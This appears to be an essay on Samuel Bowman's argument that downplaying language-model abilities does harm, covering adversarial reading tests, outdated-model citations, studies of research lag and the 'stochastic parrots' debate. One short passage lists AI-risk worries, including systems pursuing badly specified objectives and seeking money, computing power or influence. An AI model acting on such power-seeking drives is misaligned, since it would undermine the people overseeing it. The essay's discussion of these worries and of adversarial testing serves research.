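# The underclaiming objection: the argument that downplaying language models does harm

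## What the underclaiming objection says

The underclaiming objection is the argument that experts who play down what language models can do, to each other or to anyone else, are as mistaken as those who exaggerate it. Researchers who make this argument say that downplaying is also harmful, because researchers lose the trust of the people they hope to influence, and governments and other institutions are left unprepared for systems that work. Samuel Bowman (2021), in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, called the error "underclaiming", for want of a better word. He was then at New York University, working on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and he wrote the paper for his colleagues.

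### What the critics of 2020 were reacting to

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words belong where. It can continue a text from its beginning, for example by answering a question. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

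The date of a reported failure matters a lot. Bowman helped build GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. One task was a set of puzzles that required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Bowman told the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, that the first papers on GLUE left these puzzles out, with a footnote saying, in effect, that they were impossible. Soon afterwards, better-trained versions of much the same systems began to solve them.

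In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and hundreds of media outlets covered it. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3* that part of the technology community hoped, and feared, that the model brought human-like general intelligence a step closer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the hype is way too much" in a tweet quoted by the AI news site Synced (2020). In *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, the researcher deliprao admitted to pairing "GPT-3" with "hype" in tweets to contain people's expectations, as many colleagues did.

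This led to a series of deflationary critiques, which argue that language models are much less than they seem. In a typical one, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories to continue. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." From this and similar failures in physical, social and psychological reasoning, they concluded that the system performs something like "a massive act of cutting and pasting" on text it has seen. They acknowledged the test's limits. OpenAI had kept putting off their requests for access, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. They also reported that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they rephrased it as multiple choice, but replied that a user can't know in advance which wording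 will work.

Most of that essay accurately records what GPT-3 did, and someone who accepts the underclaiming objection can also accept the juice story. The problem, if there is one, is the general claim that the system learns correlations between words "and nothing more", which a handful of stories can't establish.

The best-known deflationary phrase came a year later, when the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors described large language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability. Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* introduces Bender as a sceptic of AI hype who also has plenty of concerns about the systems themselves. Critics of hype often say both that the systems do not work and that they do damage, and Bowman's argument depends on this overlap.

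### Bowman's paper

The paper appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Dublin in May 2022 under a blunter title, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022). It put the loss of credibility at the front of the abstract and gave biased systems for moderating online content and screening résumés as examples of what was at stake.

To underclaim is to state or imply that current systems are significantly less capable than they are. To overclaim is to state or imply that systems are more capable than the evidence shows, and hype is overclaiming that is widespread and public. Bowman notes that people usually overclaim about their own methods, whereas underclaiming often means disparaging existing ones. An author can underclaim by implication, citing a sound result about a system from 2017 and leaving the reader to suppose that it holds for today's systems.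 Several of Bowman's examples from the literature are of this type.

He concedes that hype is real and harmful. It encourages reckless deployment where mistakes hurt people, and it threatens the field's standing. He finds the worst of it in industry publicity and the press, but also sees it in research papers, such as a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached parity with humans. He writes about the opposite error because hype already gets attention and peer reviewers know how to police it, while a false claim that models fail at something can pass for modesty.

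There was a further purpose. When Bowman circulated the draft he described it as an attempt to introduce NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk, since he had gathered from conversations at conferences that most of them did not know the arguments. So the paper includes a short survey of four worries about highly capable AI:

- The organisations that first build it may become powerful enough to escape any accountability.
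- A system may pursue an objective that its makers specified badly, or that it learned slightly wrong.
- Systems with quite harmless goals may still seek money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal.
- Nobody may notice the danger in time, because the inner workings of large models are hard to read.

Bowman calls none of these arguments conclusive. He says only that they had resisted straightforward attempts to falsify them.

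### How underclaiming is supposed to do harm

The argument begins with the point that a research field is likely to lose credibility with funders, reporters and companies if it lets misleading claims stand. This applies whether the claims overstate or understate what language models can do, and alone it would justify little more than a reminder to be careful.

The more distinctive step in the objection concerns the operators of deployed systems. Suppose a firm sorts job applications with a language model and finds the process quick and the shortlists useful. A researcher who worries about the applicants tells the firm that the model does not understand language, hoping to dissuade it from using the model. But the firm has seen the model work for its own purposes, and concludes that the researcher does not know what she is talking about. When she then correctly warns that the model marks down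 women, the firm discounts that too, and applicants are harmed. Bowman stresses that a system can be useful and harmful at once, especially when the operator is not the one harmed. He also saw no reason to believe that larger models would fix the bias, so on his account the warning about bias still matters, while the false claim about understanding becomes less believable with each new model.

Finally, he argues that even without new ideas, cheaper computing would allow larger training runs and better models. He expects upheaval in education, medicine and law, and more effective surveillance and misinformation campaigns. Preparing for that takes technical, social and political work, and people outside the field are unlikely to do their share if experts won't admit that progress is happening. As an example of the complacency he fears, he cites the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who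 compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Bowman's argument about catastrophic risk is meant to apply to sceptics too. If the worries are sound, NLP researchers should work more on safety and press for oversight of large-scale research. If the worries rest on misunderstandings, researchers should correct them before money is wasted or public fear holds back useful technology. In both cases, someone has to give a credible account of what the systems can and cannot do.

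### Criticism that the objection leaves alone

The objection concerns false or misleading negative claims. A researcher who shows that a current model fails at a task, and names the model and the task, has not underclaimed, however bad the result. A person can also accept the objection without thinking well of the AI industry. In the 2023 interview, while he was on sabbatical at the AI company Anthropic, Bowman told Potts that "over-hyping is real" and that he had aimed the paper much more at how researchers talk to one another than at what they tell the press. Potts said that he winces when someone cites a 2017 paper to show that models cannot handle negation, and also when someone remarks in passing that models have "solved" the labelling of parts of speech. The NLP researcher Douwe Kiela, in *Less Hype, More Caution*, thought that the field might be close to a change as large as the industrial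 revolution, and asked his readers to be extra wary of hype.

Deciding whether a particular negative claim is false can be hard. Bowman had argued on Twitter the previous autumn that language models can reason with negation, and Potts had disagreed. They eventually worked out that they had been running different tests. The models coped when they had to continue a natural short story involving negation, but struggled when Potts asked the sort of question a semanticist would ask. The claim that models cannot handle negation was therefore false in general, but still a useful warning for a lawyer deciding whether to trust a model with a contract.

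### Four premises and the evidence they need

The objection breaks into four claims, and a reader may accept some without the others:

1. Underclaiming is common.
2. It costs researchers credibility.
3. It leaves policy unprepared.
4. These costs are too large to accept as the price of fighting hype.

Showing that underclaiming is common would require a fair sample of negative claims, each checked against the best systems of its own date, since a claim that GPT-3 could not do something can be true even if its successors can. Bowman offers well-chosen examples and a few small samples of papers, which establish that the error happens, even in respected work, but not how often it happens across the field. He also told Potts that he had occasionally heard colleagues say outright that describing a system as weaker than it was could be excusable, even desirable, which is telling but anecdotal.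 A wider sample would weaken the premise that underclaiming is common if it showed that such claims were rare or mostly true when made. The premise would hold even if hype was not the cause. Researchers promoting a new method have reason to make older ones look bad, and authors carelessly copy outdated citations from each other. When a reader of the draft raised this with Bowman, he agreed that he had been too charitable about some authors' motives.

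*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman, 2022) reports a survey in which 327 active NLP researchers responded to contested statements and guessed how many of their peers would agree. About half (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could in some non-trivial sense understand language, and 57% saw recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve any important problem in the field, but respondents had guessed that 47% would. Researchers who overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale may well feel a duty to play down what models can do, though this is conjecture. The survey cannot settle how common underclaiming is, because its questions covered what models might do in principle and not what existing ones did. The respondents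 also made up only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

The claim about credibility concerns how listeners react, so it needs evidence from them. Operators or officials could report that they stopped heeding a group of researchers after seeing a system do what those researchers had ruled out. Experiments could also test whether people discount a warning about bias from someone who has just been wrong about ability. Bowman argues for the premise but names no operator who behaved as he describes. His account is plausible, but it is also plausible that firms ignore warnings about bias because heeding them costs money, whatever the researchers said earlier about understanding. Evidence that audiences punish exaggerated claims more heavily than pessimistic ones would weaken the premise further.

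Unprepared policy is the hardest of the four to show because it requires several things to be true. Experts must have denied or minimised an advance, policymakers must have heard and believed them, and they must have failed to act for that reason when acting would have helped. Experts' views could reach policymakers through the press, since major news venues sometimes ask NLP researchers to explain the technology to the public, as Wilson (2025) notes in *NLP Meets the World*, which recommends ways to do it well. Documents in which officials cite sceptical experts as a reason to wait would strongly support the premise. Cases where governments were unprepared although experts had warned them, or where something else explains the inaction, would count against it. Nicholas Carlini suggests one such explanation in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, where he finds that many reasonable researchers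 dismiss fairly mundane risks because the loudest arguments about AI doom sound like science fiction. NLP researchers were also not uniformly dismissive in 2022. Michael and colleagues found that 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

A critic of hype could accept the argument so far and still think some loss of trust is worthwhile if blunt scepticism keeps bad systems out of hospitals and courts. Bowman argues that nobody has to choose between the two harms, because better tests and more careful writing should reduce both overclaiming and underclaiming, and so he does not weigh one against the other. If he is right, giving up underclaiming would lose almost nothing, since accurate reporting would achieve whatever underclaiming was meant to achieve. His argument fails if falsely denying that a system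 can do something protects people where an accurate but more complicated answer would not.

Potts has felt the temptation to downplay what models can do. He described emails he gets from people who want to judge job applications with a model built on his group's film-review data and cannot get the software to run. His urge is to tell them "No way", even though some version of the project would probably work. Bowman answered that the evidence in such a case is already bad enough, and that a researcher can show quite rigorously how the scheme will go wrong. That seems right for the résumé screener, but it is less clear what to say to someone whose system works most of the time.

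## Old failures cited as current ones

Much of Bowman's evidence for underclaiming consists of cases where later authors cite accurate findings about old systems as if they held for current ones. His main example is a reading test from 2017.

### The distracting sentence

SQuAD is a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which a model answers by picking out a stretch of the paragraph. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, gives partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed to have almost caught up. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that the systems relied on superficial cues, such as words that appear in both question and paragraph. To test this, they ended each paragraph with an extra sentence that looked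 like an answer to the question but wasn't one.

Jia and Liang tested one of the stronger systems on a paragraph that mentioned John Elway's Super Bowl XXXIII win at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system correctly answered Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

A program drafted each sentence. It first changed key words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then took a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park", and combined the two into a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. AddSent,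 the harsher version of the attack, tried every remaining sentence on the system and kept the one that made the system's answer worst. The milder version, AddOneSent, added one of the remaining sentences at random.

Under AddSent, the average score of 16 published systems fell from 75 to 36. When Jia and Liang used strings of words with no grammar, the average score of four systems fell to 7. People's scores also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because of how it selects sentences. If several groups of people answer versions of the same question, one of them will probably make a mistake, and AddSent counts that mistake. On AddOneSent, people lost only 3.4 points.

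The 2017 systems had learned the task from the SQuAD questions. From 2018, researchers first trained a model on a large body of ordinary text (pretraining) and then on the task. BERT, which Google released that autumn, is the best-known early example, and XLNet followed in 2019. Bowman gathered their scores on the same attack. The table compares them with the scores of two 2017 systems and of humans.

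| | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble (2017) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single (2017) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

Bowman compares XLNet-Base with ReasoNet, which did best on ordinary questions among the 16 systems that Jia and Liang tested. Under AddSent, ReasoNet scored 61 points short of a perfect 100, and XLNet-Base scored 31 points short. Bowman concludes that two years of progress had cut the error in half. This slightly overstates the progress, because Mnemonic Reader withstood the attack better than ReasoNet did. Compared with Mnemonic Reader's error of 53 points, XLNet-Base's was about two-fifths lower.

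The weakness also hadn't gone away. Adding a single random sentence lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points and people's by 3. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, tested BERT-Base on a different mix of distracting examples, drawn partly from Jia and Liang's, and its score fell from 82.7 on ordinary questions to 48.8. Training on tricky examples raised that score to 84.1. But when the only tricky examples in training were ones with distracting sentences, the model's score on reworded questions fell from 73.1 to 26.4.

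### What later papers made of it

Papers that cite Jia and Liang's 2017 result often leave out what kind of system it came from. Bowman's main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen. Linzen cites the result to support the claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar kinds of input is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers from the same period.

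Linzen's conclusion may well have been right in 2020, since a distracting sentence still lowered the newer models' scores more than people's. But his evidence was out of date, which affects how large a failure the reader imagines. Someone who looks up the citation finds systems that score about 39, when a system that scored 69 had been available for a year. Bowman knew of no scores on this attack from any model newer than 2019, so he could say that the old figures no longer described the best systems, but not how much of the problem remained when he wrote.

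He makes a related complaint about papers that cite an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about meaning as though it were a finding about test scores.

### Old models in new papers

An author can also run a new experiment on an old model. Papers that analyse a model's weaknesses usually come out well after the paper that announced its successes. Bowman measured this gap in a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a large NLP conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A similar check of EMNLP, another large conference, in late 2021 gave a median of about two years.

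Ten papers is a very small sample. If a quarter of the papers in the track had studied newer models, a random ten would still have included no such papers about 6% of the time. The sample also comes from one track of one conference, and it measures the age of the models, not the accuracy of the papers' claims.

Bowman grants that the delay is often reasonable, since good analysis takes time and researchers who want to reproduce an earlier effect need the model that showed it. But he worries that someone who reads the whole literature on a problem will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of systems from several years earlier, and may conclude that the successes should not be trusted.

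Bowman is less forgiving of papers that studied only BERT. Newer models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa had nearly the same design and software interface, so researchers could usually have run the same analysis on them with little extra work. Sometimes the results would have been completely different. On a set of Winograd pronoun puzzles like those in GLUE, BERT does slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa gets 96% right. A paper that tested only BERT would have reported that pretrained models lack the common sense to solve these puzzles, even though a model that could solve nearly all of them was already available. Bowman chose a striking contrast, and the gap between models can be much smaller. BERT-Base and XLNet-Base were only five points apart on the distracting sentences.

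### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Even a new model's low score can mislead if researchers built the test to produce low scores. An adversarial test set consists of examples chosen because some model gets them wrong. Typically, crowdworkers try examples on a model in real time and earn a reward for finding ones it gets wrong, which the researchers keep.

Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 items correctly, and researchers make a new test from the 500 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on the new test because the test contains only items it missed. A near copy of the model also makes 500 errors on the full set, 400 of them on the same items, so it gets 100 of the new test's 500 items right and scores 20%. Both models are right on 95% of the full set, but a reader can't learn that from their scores on the new test.

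The new test can also rank models wrongly. A third model, built differently, might be right on only 90% of the 10,000 items. If its 1,000 errors were independent of the first model's, it would miss about 50 items in the new test and score 90%, far ahead of two better models. Real models tend to fail on the same items, so the reversal would usually be milder. But in his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman gives such distorted rankings as one reason he calls the method "unfixably broken" as a source of benchmarks.

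The same procedure could produce a test on which a careful, well-qualified person scores 0%. Many questions about language call for judgement, so even that person will sometimes disagree with the majority answer, and the test could consist only of those disagreements. Bowman still thinks adversarial collection is promising for gathering training data and for finding where a model goes wrong. For a benchmark, he recommends what he calls the slow, boring way, which is to hire careful workers to collect a representative sample of the task and check it thoroughly, even if the test ends up smaller.

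Jia and Liang's AddSent has some of this problem, since it picks the added sentence that each system handles worst. But it starts from an ordinary sample of questions, so a system that ignored the added sentences would have kept its normal score. That isn't possible on a test made only of questions the system failed. Bowman thinks several authors overlooked this when they cited results from an adversarial inference test that Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020. One group cited the scores as evidence that language models ignore negation.

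Bowman also criticises the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender and her co-authors, which cites low scores on a test that researchers had filtered using weak models as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place". He concedes that filtering with weak models doesn't guarantee a score of zero, but it can still lower scores by an arbitrary amount for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

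### Other reasons to run models down

Bowman presents all this as an overreaction to hype. A reader of his draft did not dispute his criticism of the individual papers, but blamed self-promotion and careless citation rather than hype. The reader pointed out that academics underclaim in many fields, including ones that nobody hypes, often because they want to show that their own work solves a practical problem that is still open. The reader added that academics keep citing the usual paper on a point without checking it, sometimes even after its retraction.

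Bowman's own examples fit this account fairly well. One 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang to introduce a new method for fixing the problem. The reader remarked that saying NLP systems can't do something while presenting one that can would be a strange way to calm the hype. Another was a broad survey of attacks on machine learning systems, and its description of the 2017 result, including the words "state of the art", was probably copied from an older one.

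A second commenter gave a recent example, the announcement of Delphi, a system for ethical judgements. Delphi was reported to score 91% and GPT-3 52%, which is about what guessing would give. According to the commenter, GPT-3 reached about 84% once its testers had improved the instructions and included a few worked examples, and the abstract did not mention this. The gap between GPT-3's two scores came from elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. Authors have much more reason to do this work for their own system than for a rival's.

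Bowman largely conceded the point, and an earlier version of his paper had included a section on such motives. He defended removing it partly because authors are more likely to keep reading a critic who assumes the best of them. He also noted that a growing share of NLP work, possibly a majority, consisted of analysis and new datasets, where researchers have no method of their own to promote and so have different incentives.

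The disagreement affects the remedy. If researchers disparage old models to promote new ones, a warning about overcorrecting for hype won't stop them, but a peer reviewer who demands a fair comparison with a current model might. The disagreement also affects whether underclaiming can be justified. An author who exaggerates a rival system's faults isn't protecting anyone from hype, so no public benefit offsets the harm. The reader also pointed out that researchers waste effort on problems others have already solved, a harm Bowman had missed.

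### The lag in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021 researchers in medicine, law, education and many other fields have begun to test language models, and there are now far larger counts than Bowman's. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort through 112,303 papers published since 2022 and found 18,574 that evaluated named language models on practical tasks. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

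The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier. For scale, about 8 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, or roughly 9%, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of testing, so for the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap shrank to 3.8 points when they assumed a full year and grew to 14.8 when they assumed no delay. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.5. Most of the 810 papers also identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5, though OpenAI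 has offered several models under that name. When they used the paper's date to guess the model, the median gap for the whole collection fell only slightly, to 9.0.

The same drift appears in medicine, measured in months. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could date the models in about half of them. The average time from a model's release to the publication of a study about it rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that increase is automatic, because a model that gets no further updates grows older every month. Researchers did move to newer models, but not fast enough to stop the average from rising. If they had kept to the mix of models they were using in 2023, it would have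 reached almost 33 months.

Eighteen months is shorter than the lag in Bowman's NAACL sample, but he took a median over a handful of papers in another field, and models now change faster. The differences within medicine are more informative. Randomised trials, which randomly assign participants to use a model or not and provide the most trusted evidence, studied models with a median age of 21 months, compared with 3 months for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

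Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanation, that trials take longer. Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies. But 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of the preprints. This suggests that the choice of model contributes more to the lag than the slowness of careful research. However, the comparison among current families included only 22 trials, so it can't exclude a modest effect of delay.

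Reproducing earlier work with the same model has become harder. Anyone can still run BERT, because its code and weights are public, but most medical studies now use commercial models, which the companies withdraw. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired by the time of publication or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement. If such a paper reports a failure, other researchers can try the task on a newer model, but they can't check whether the original test was fair.

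Some authors acknowledge the delay. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* warns that its models dated from late 2023 and that significant advances had followed before publication. Often the reader can't tell how old a result is. The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that only 39% of the studies it covered gave the date on which the researchers questioned the chatbot.

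Testing an old model does little harm if the conclusion covers only that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the practice is becoming more common. They also counted the papers that combined several faults: a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, a test that left out important settings or made little effort at elicitation, a general conclusion, and no comparison with human performance. In fields where a reader would expect that comparison, 8.9% of papers had all of these faults. Requiring only one of the last two, rather than both, raises the figure to 36.8%.

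These figures don't measure how often papers underclaim, because they include favourable papers as well as unfavourable ones, and because a newer model might fail in the same way. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Neither they nor Bin Tareaf and colleagues repeated the tests on better models, so it is unknown how many of the negative conclusions are false.

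The researchers expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found a difference of 0.3 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Old models are also common in enthusiastic papers, which suggests that the lag is due more to habit, cost or convenience than to any wish to make AI look weak.

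## Claims that language models cannot understand in principle

Some deflationary critiques concern what any language model could learn, however large, so they are supposed to hold even after better models make earlier low test scores out of date. The best known comes from Bender and Koller (2020), whose paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argues that a system that learns only by predicting text has no way to learn what the text means. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a later account of the debate, the dispute began with a blog post and a response to it, a discussion on Twitter followed in 2018, and the paper won a prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

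### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for, which Bender and Koller call communicative intents. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, this relation is the set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i) such that people can use e to convey i. Understanding e means working out i from it.

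Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, and a listener needs more than the dictionary meanings of the words to work them out. In an example from *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2025), A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B answers, "I didn't say that." Both know what "yes" means in English, but they can still disagree about what B meant by it.

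The conclusion follows from this definition of meaning because training text contains only one half of each pair, the expressions without the intents. More text only adds more expressions, so the argument is supposed to hold for a model of any size.

Bender and Koller illustrate this claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

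While A chats about her day, the octopus may pass as B, since such messages mostly serve to keep people company. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. A useful answer requires some knowledge of sticks and bears, which the octopus lacks.

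Bender and Koller give two further examples that are closer to real software. In one, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then asks it to run one. In the other, someone trains a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, then shows it a photo and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are "ridiculous", but the unfairness is meant to show exactly what the training data left out.

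Bender and Koller also limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text, which people who repeat it often forget. A model that also learns from captioned pictures, or from reading exercises with marked answers, gets some information beyond form and might learn some meaning from it. Colleagues pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what another program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests would partly connect the code to its effects, if the developer had equipped the model to recognise them. The argument as stated largely doesn't apply to today's chatbots, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and train many of them on images.

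### What follows for performance

Bowman calls the proof "straightforward and convincing" under some but not all mainstream definitions of meaning. He objects to what people infer from it, arguing that it implies nothing about how well a model will do at a task that takes place entirely in text. He imagines a translation program that interprets each sentence by consulting a rich internal model of the world. If the program built that model from text alone, then by Bender and Koller's definition it translates without reference to meaning, however good the translations are.

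Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such programs ever became as accurate as ones that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. The surprising consequence, they add, might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

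Elsewhere in the paper, however, they also predict performance. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and they test GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. They asked it for help against the bear. Its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also had it complete the sentence "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once it gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

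The claim about arithmetic could be checked, and it was already false when the conference took place. OpenAI had described GPT-3 that May, and it too had learned only by predicting text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3, after seeing some worked examples, correctly answered every two-digit addition in their test, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about 25% of the four-digit ones. GPT-3 could easily add three and five, though the steep fall in accuracy suggests that it had not learned a general method for adding.

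Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 arranges numerals correctly without knowing what they stand for. That would keep the definition intact, but they would have to admit that arithmetic was never a test of meaning. They could give the same reply about the bear, or about any other question that a model answers in text.

Bowman mainly objects to papers that cite the argument as if it were a finding about test results. His first example is a 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues, which cites Bender and Koller for the claim that large models are "simply better in leveraging biased patterns" than at understanding the task. He calls this misleading, because the proof isn't about how particular models behave. He is a little hard on Utama here, since Bender and Koller also review experiments that found just this about BERT, a model from 2018. In one, BERT's good results on a test of reasoning fell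 to chance when researchers added negated versions of the test items. In another, its results fell well below chance on examples built to defeat simple shortcuts. The cited claim is therefore in Bender and Koller's paper, as a report of what others had measured. But a reader who sees only the citation can't tell whether it refers to a measured weakness of one old model or a proven limit on all of them.

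Bowman's second example is a clearer mistake. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cite Bender and Koller as showing that nobody can learn the meaning of language from its form alone. They then propose a new regularisation technique, an adjustment to the training procedure, for a model that still learns from form alone. If the argument is right, no such adjustment can help. Readers will naturally assume the problem lies in recent models and that better engineering could fix it. Bowman lists several other papers with similar problems, but he doesn't say how many papers cite the argument correctly, so we can't tell from his list how common the mistake is.

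### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, introduced the term "stochastic parrot". Most of the paper is about the energy that ever larger models use, the bias in text collected from the internet, and the effort that researchers divert from other approaches. The term appears in a passage on why people find the output meaningful. One example is a plausible series of questions and answers that GPT-3 produced about the Wagner group of Russian mercenaries. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that such text only seems coherent, and that readers supply the coherence. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

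The last few words repeat the argument of 2020, but the rest goes further. A few lines earlier, the paper says that the text a language model generates isn't grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind, and that it can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reasonable ground for denying that the model intends to communicate, but a weaker one for denying that it forms any picture of the world while learning to predict text. Researchers can investigate whether it does by studying its inner workings.

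Several of the paper's warnings depend on language models producing good output, so reading the phrase to mean that the models were harmless or useless misses much of the paper. The authors expected people to sell term papers written by language models. They also reported that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and feared that extremists would fill message boards with such text to attract recruits.

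Bender has since explained what she meant by "stochastic parrots." In December 2024, she told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* that the phrase is "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand. She returned to it in a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that the phrase was not an insult and had only ever referred to language models that generate text, not to all AI. On this account, the phrase does not rate how capable those models are.

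*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, applies this reading consistently. Its author, a self-described AI sceptic, thinks the metaphor is close to perfect because a model produces a statistical guess about what text should come next. He also thinks the models are plainly useful to millions of people and that sceptics should stop denying it. He would rather argue that useful things can still do harm, and he compares the models to guns. He thinks schools should keep them out because they spare students the effort of thinking. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected strongly to the essay, in part because it called them AI sceptics and said they had meant the metaphor as derogatory. He withdrew the word "derogatory" but kept the description of them as sceptics.

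If the metaphor is not a claim about capability, most of the disagreement with Bowman disappears, since he never claimed that language models have communicative intents. But the metaphor is still a description that can be tested. It is wrong if a model does more than stitch together sequences it has observed, whether or not anyone meant it as a prediction.

### Right by chance

Bender has also made stronger statements than the metaphor requires. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender (2024) said that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". According to *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, she added that "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives a random stock answer to any question.

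Taken literally, the comparison to a Magic 8 ball implies that language models answer questions no better than chance, since the ball's answers have nothing to do with the question. Language models had been doing better than that for years. DeBERTa solved nearly all of the pronoun puzzles that Bowman cites, while guessing would solve about half, and that gap is too large to be luck.

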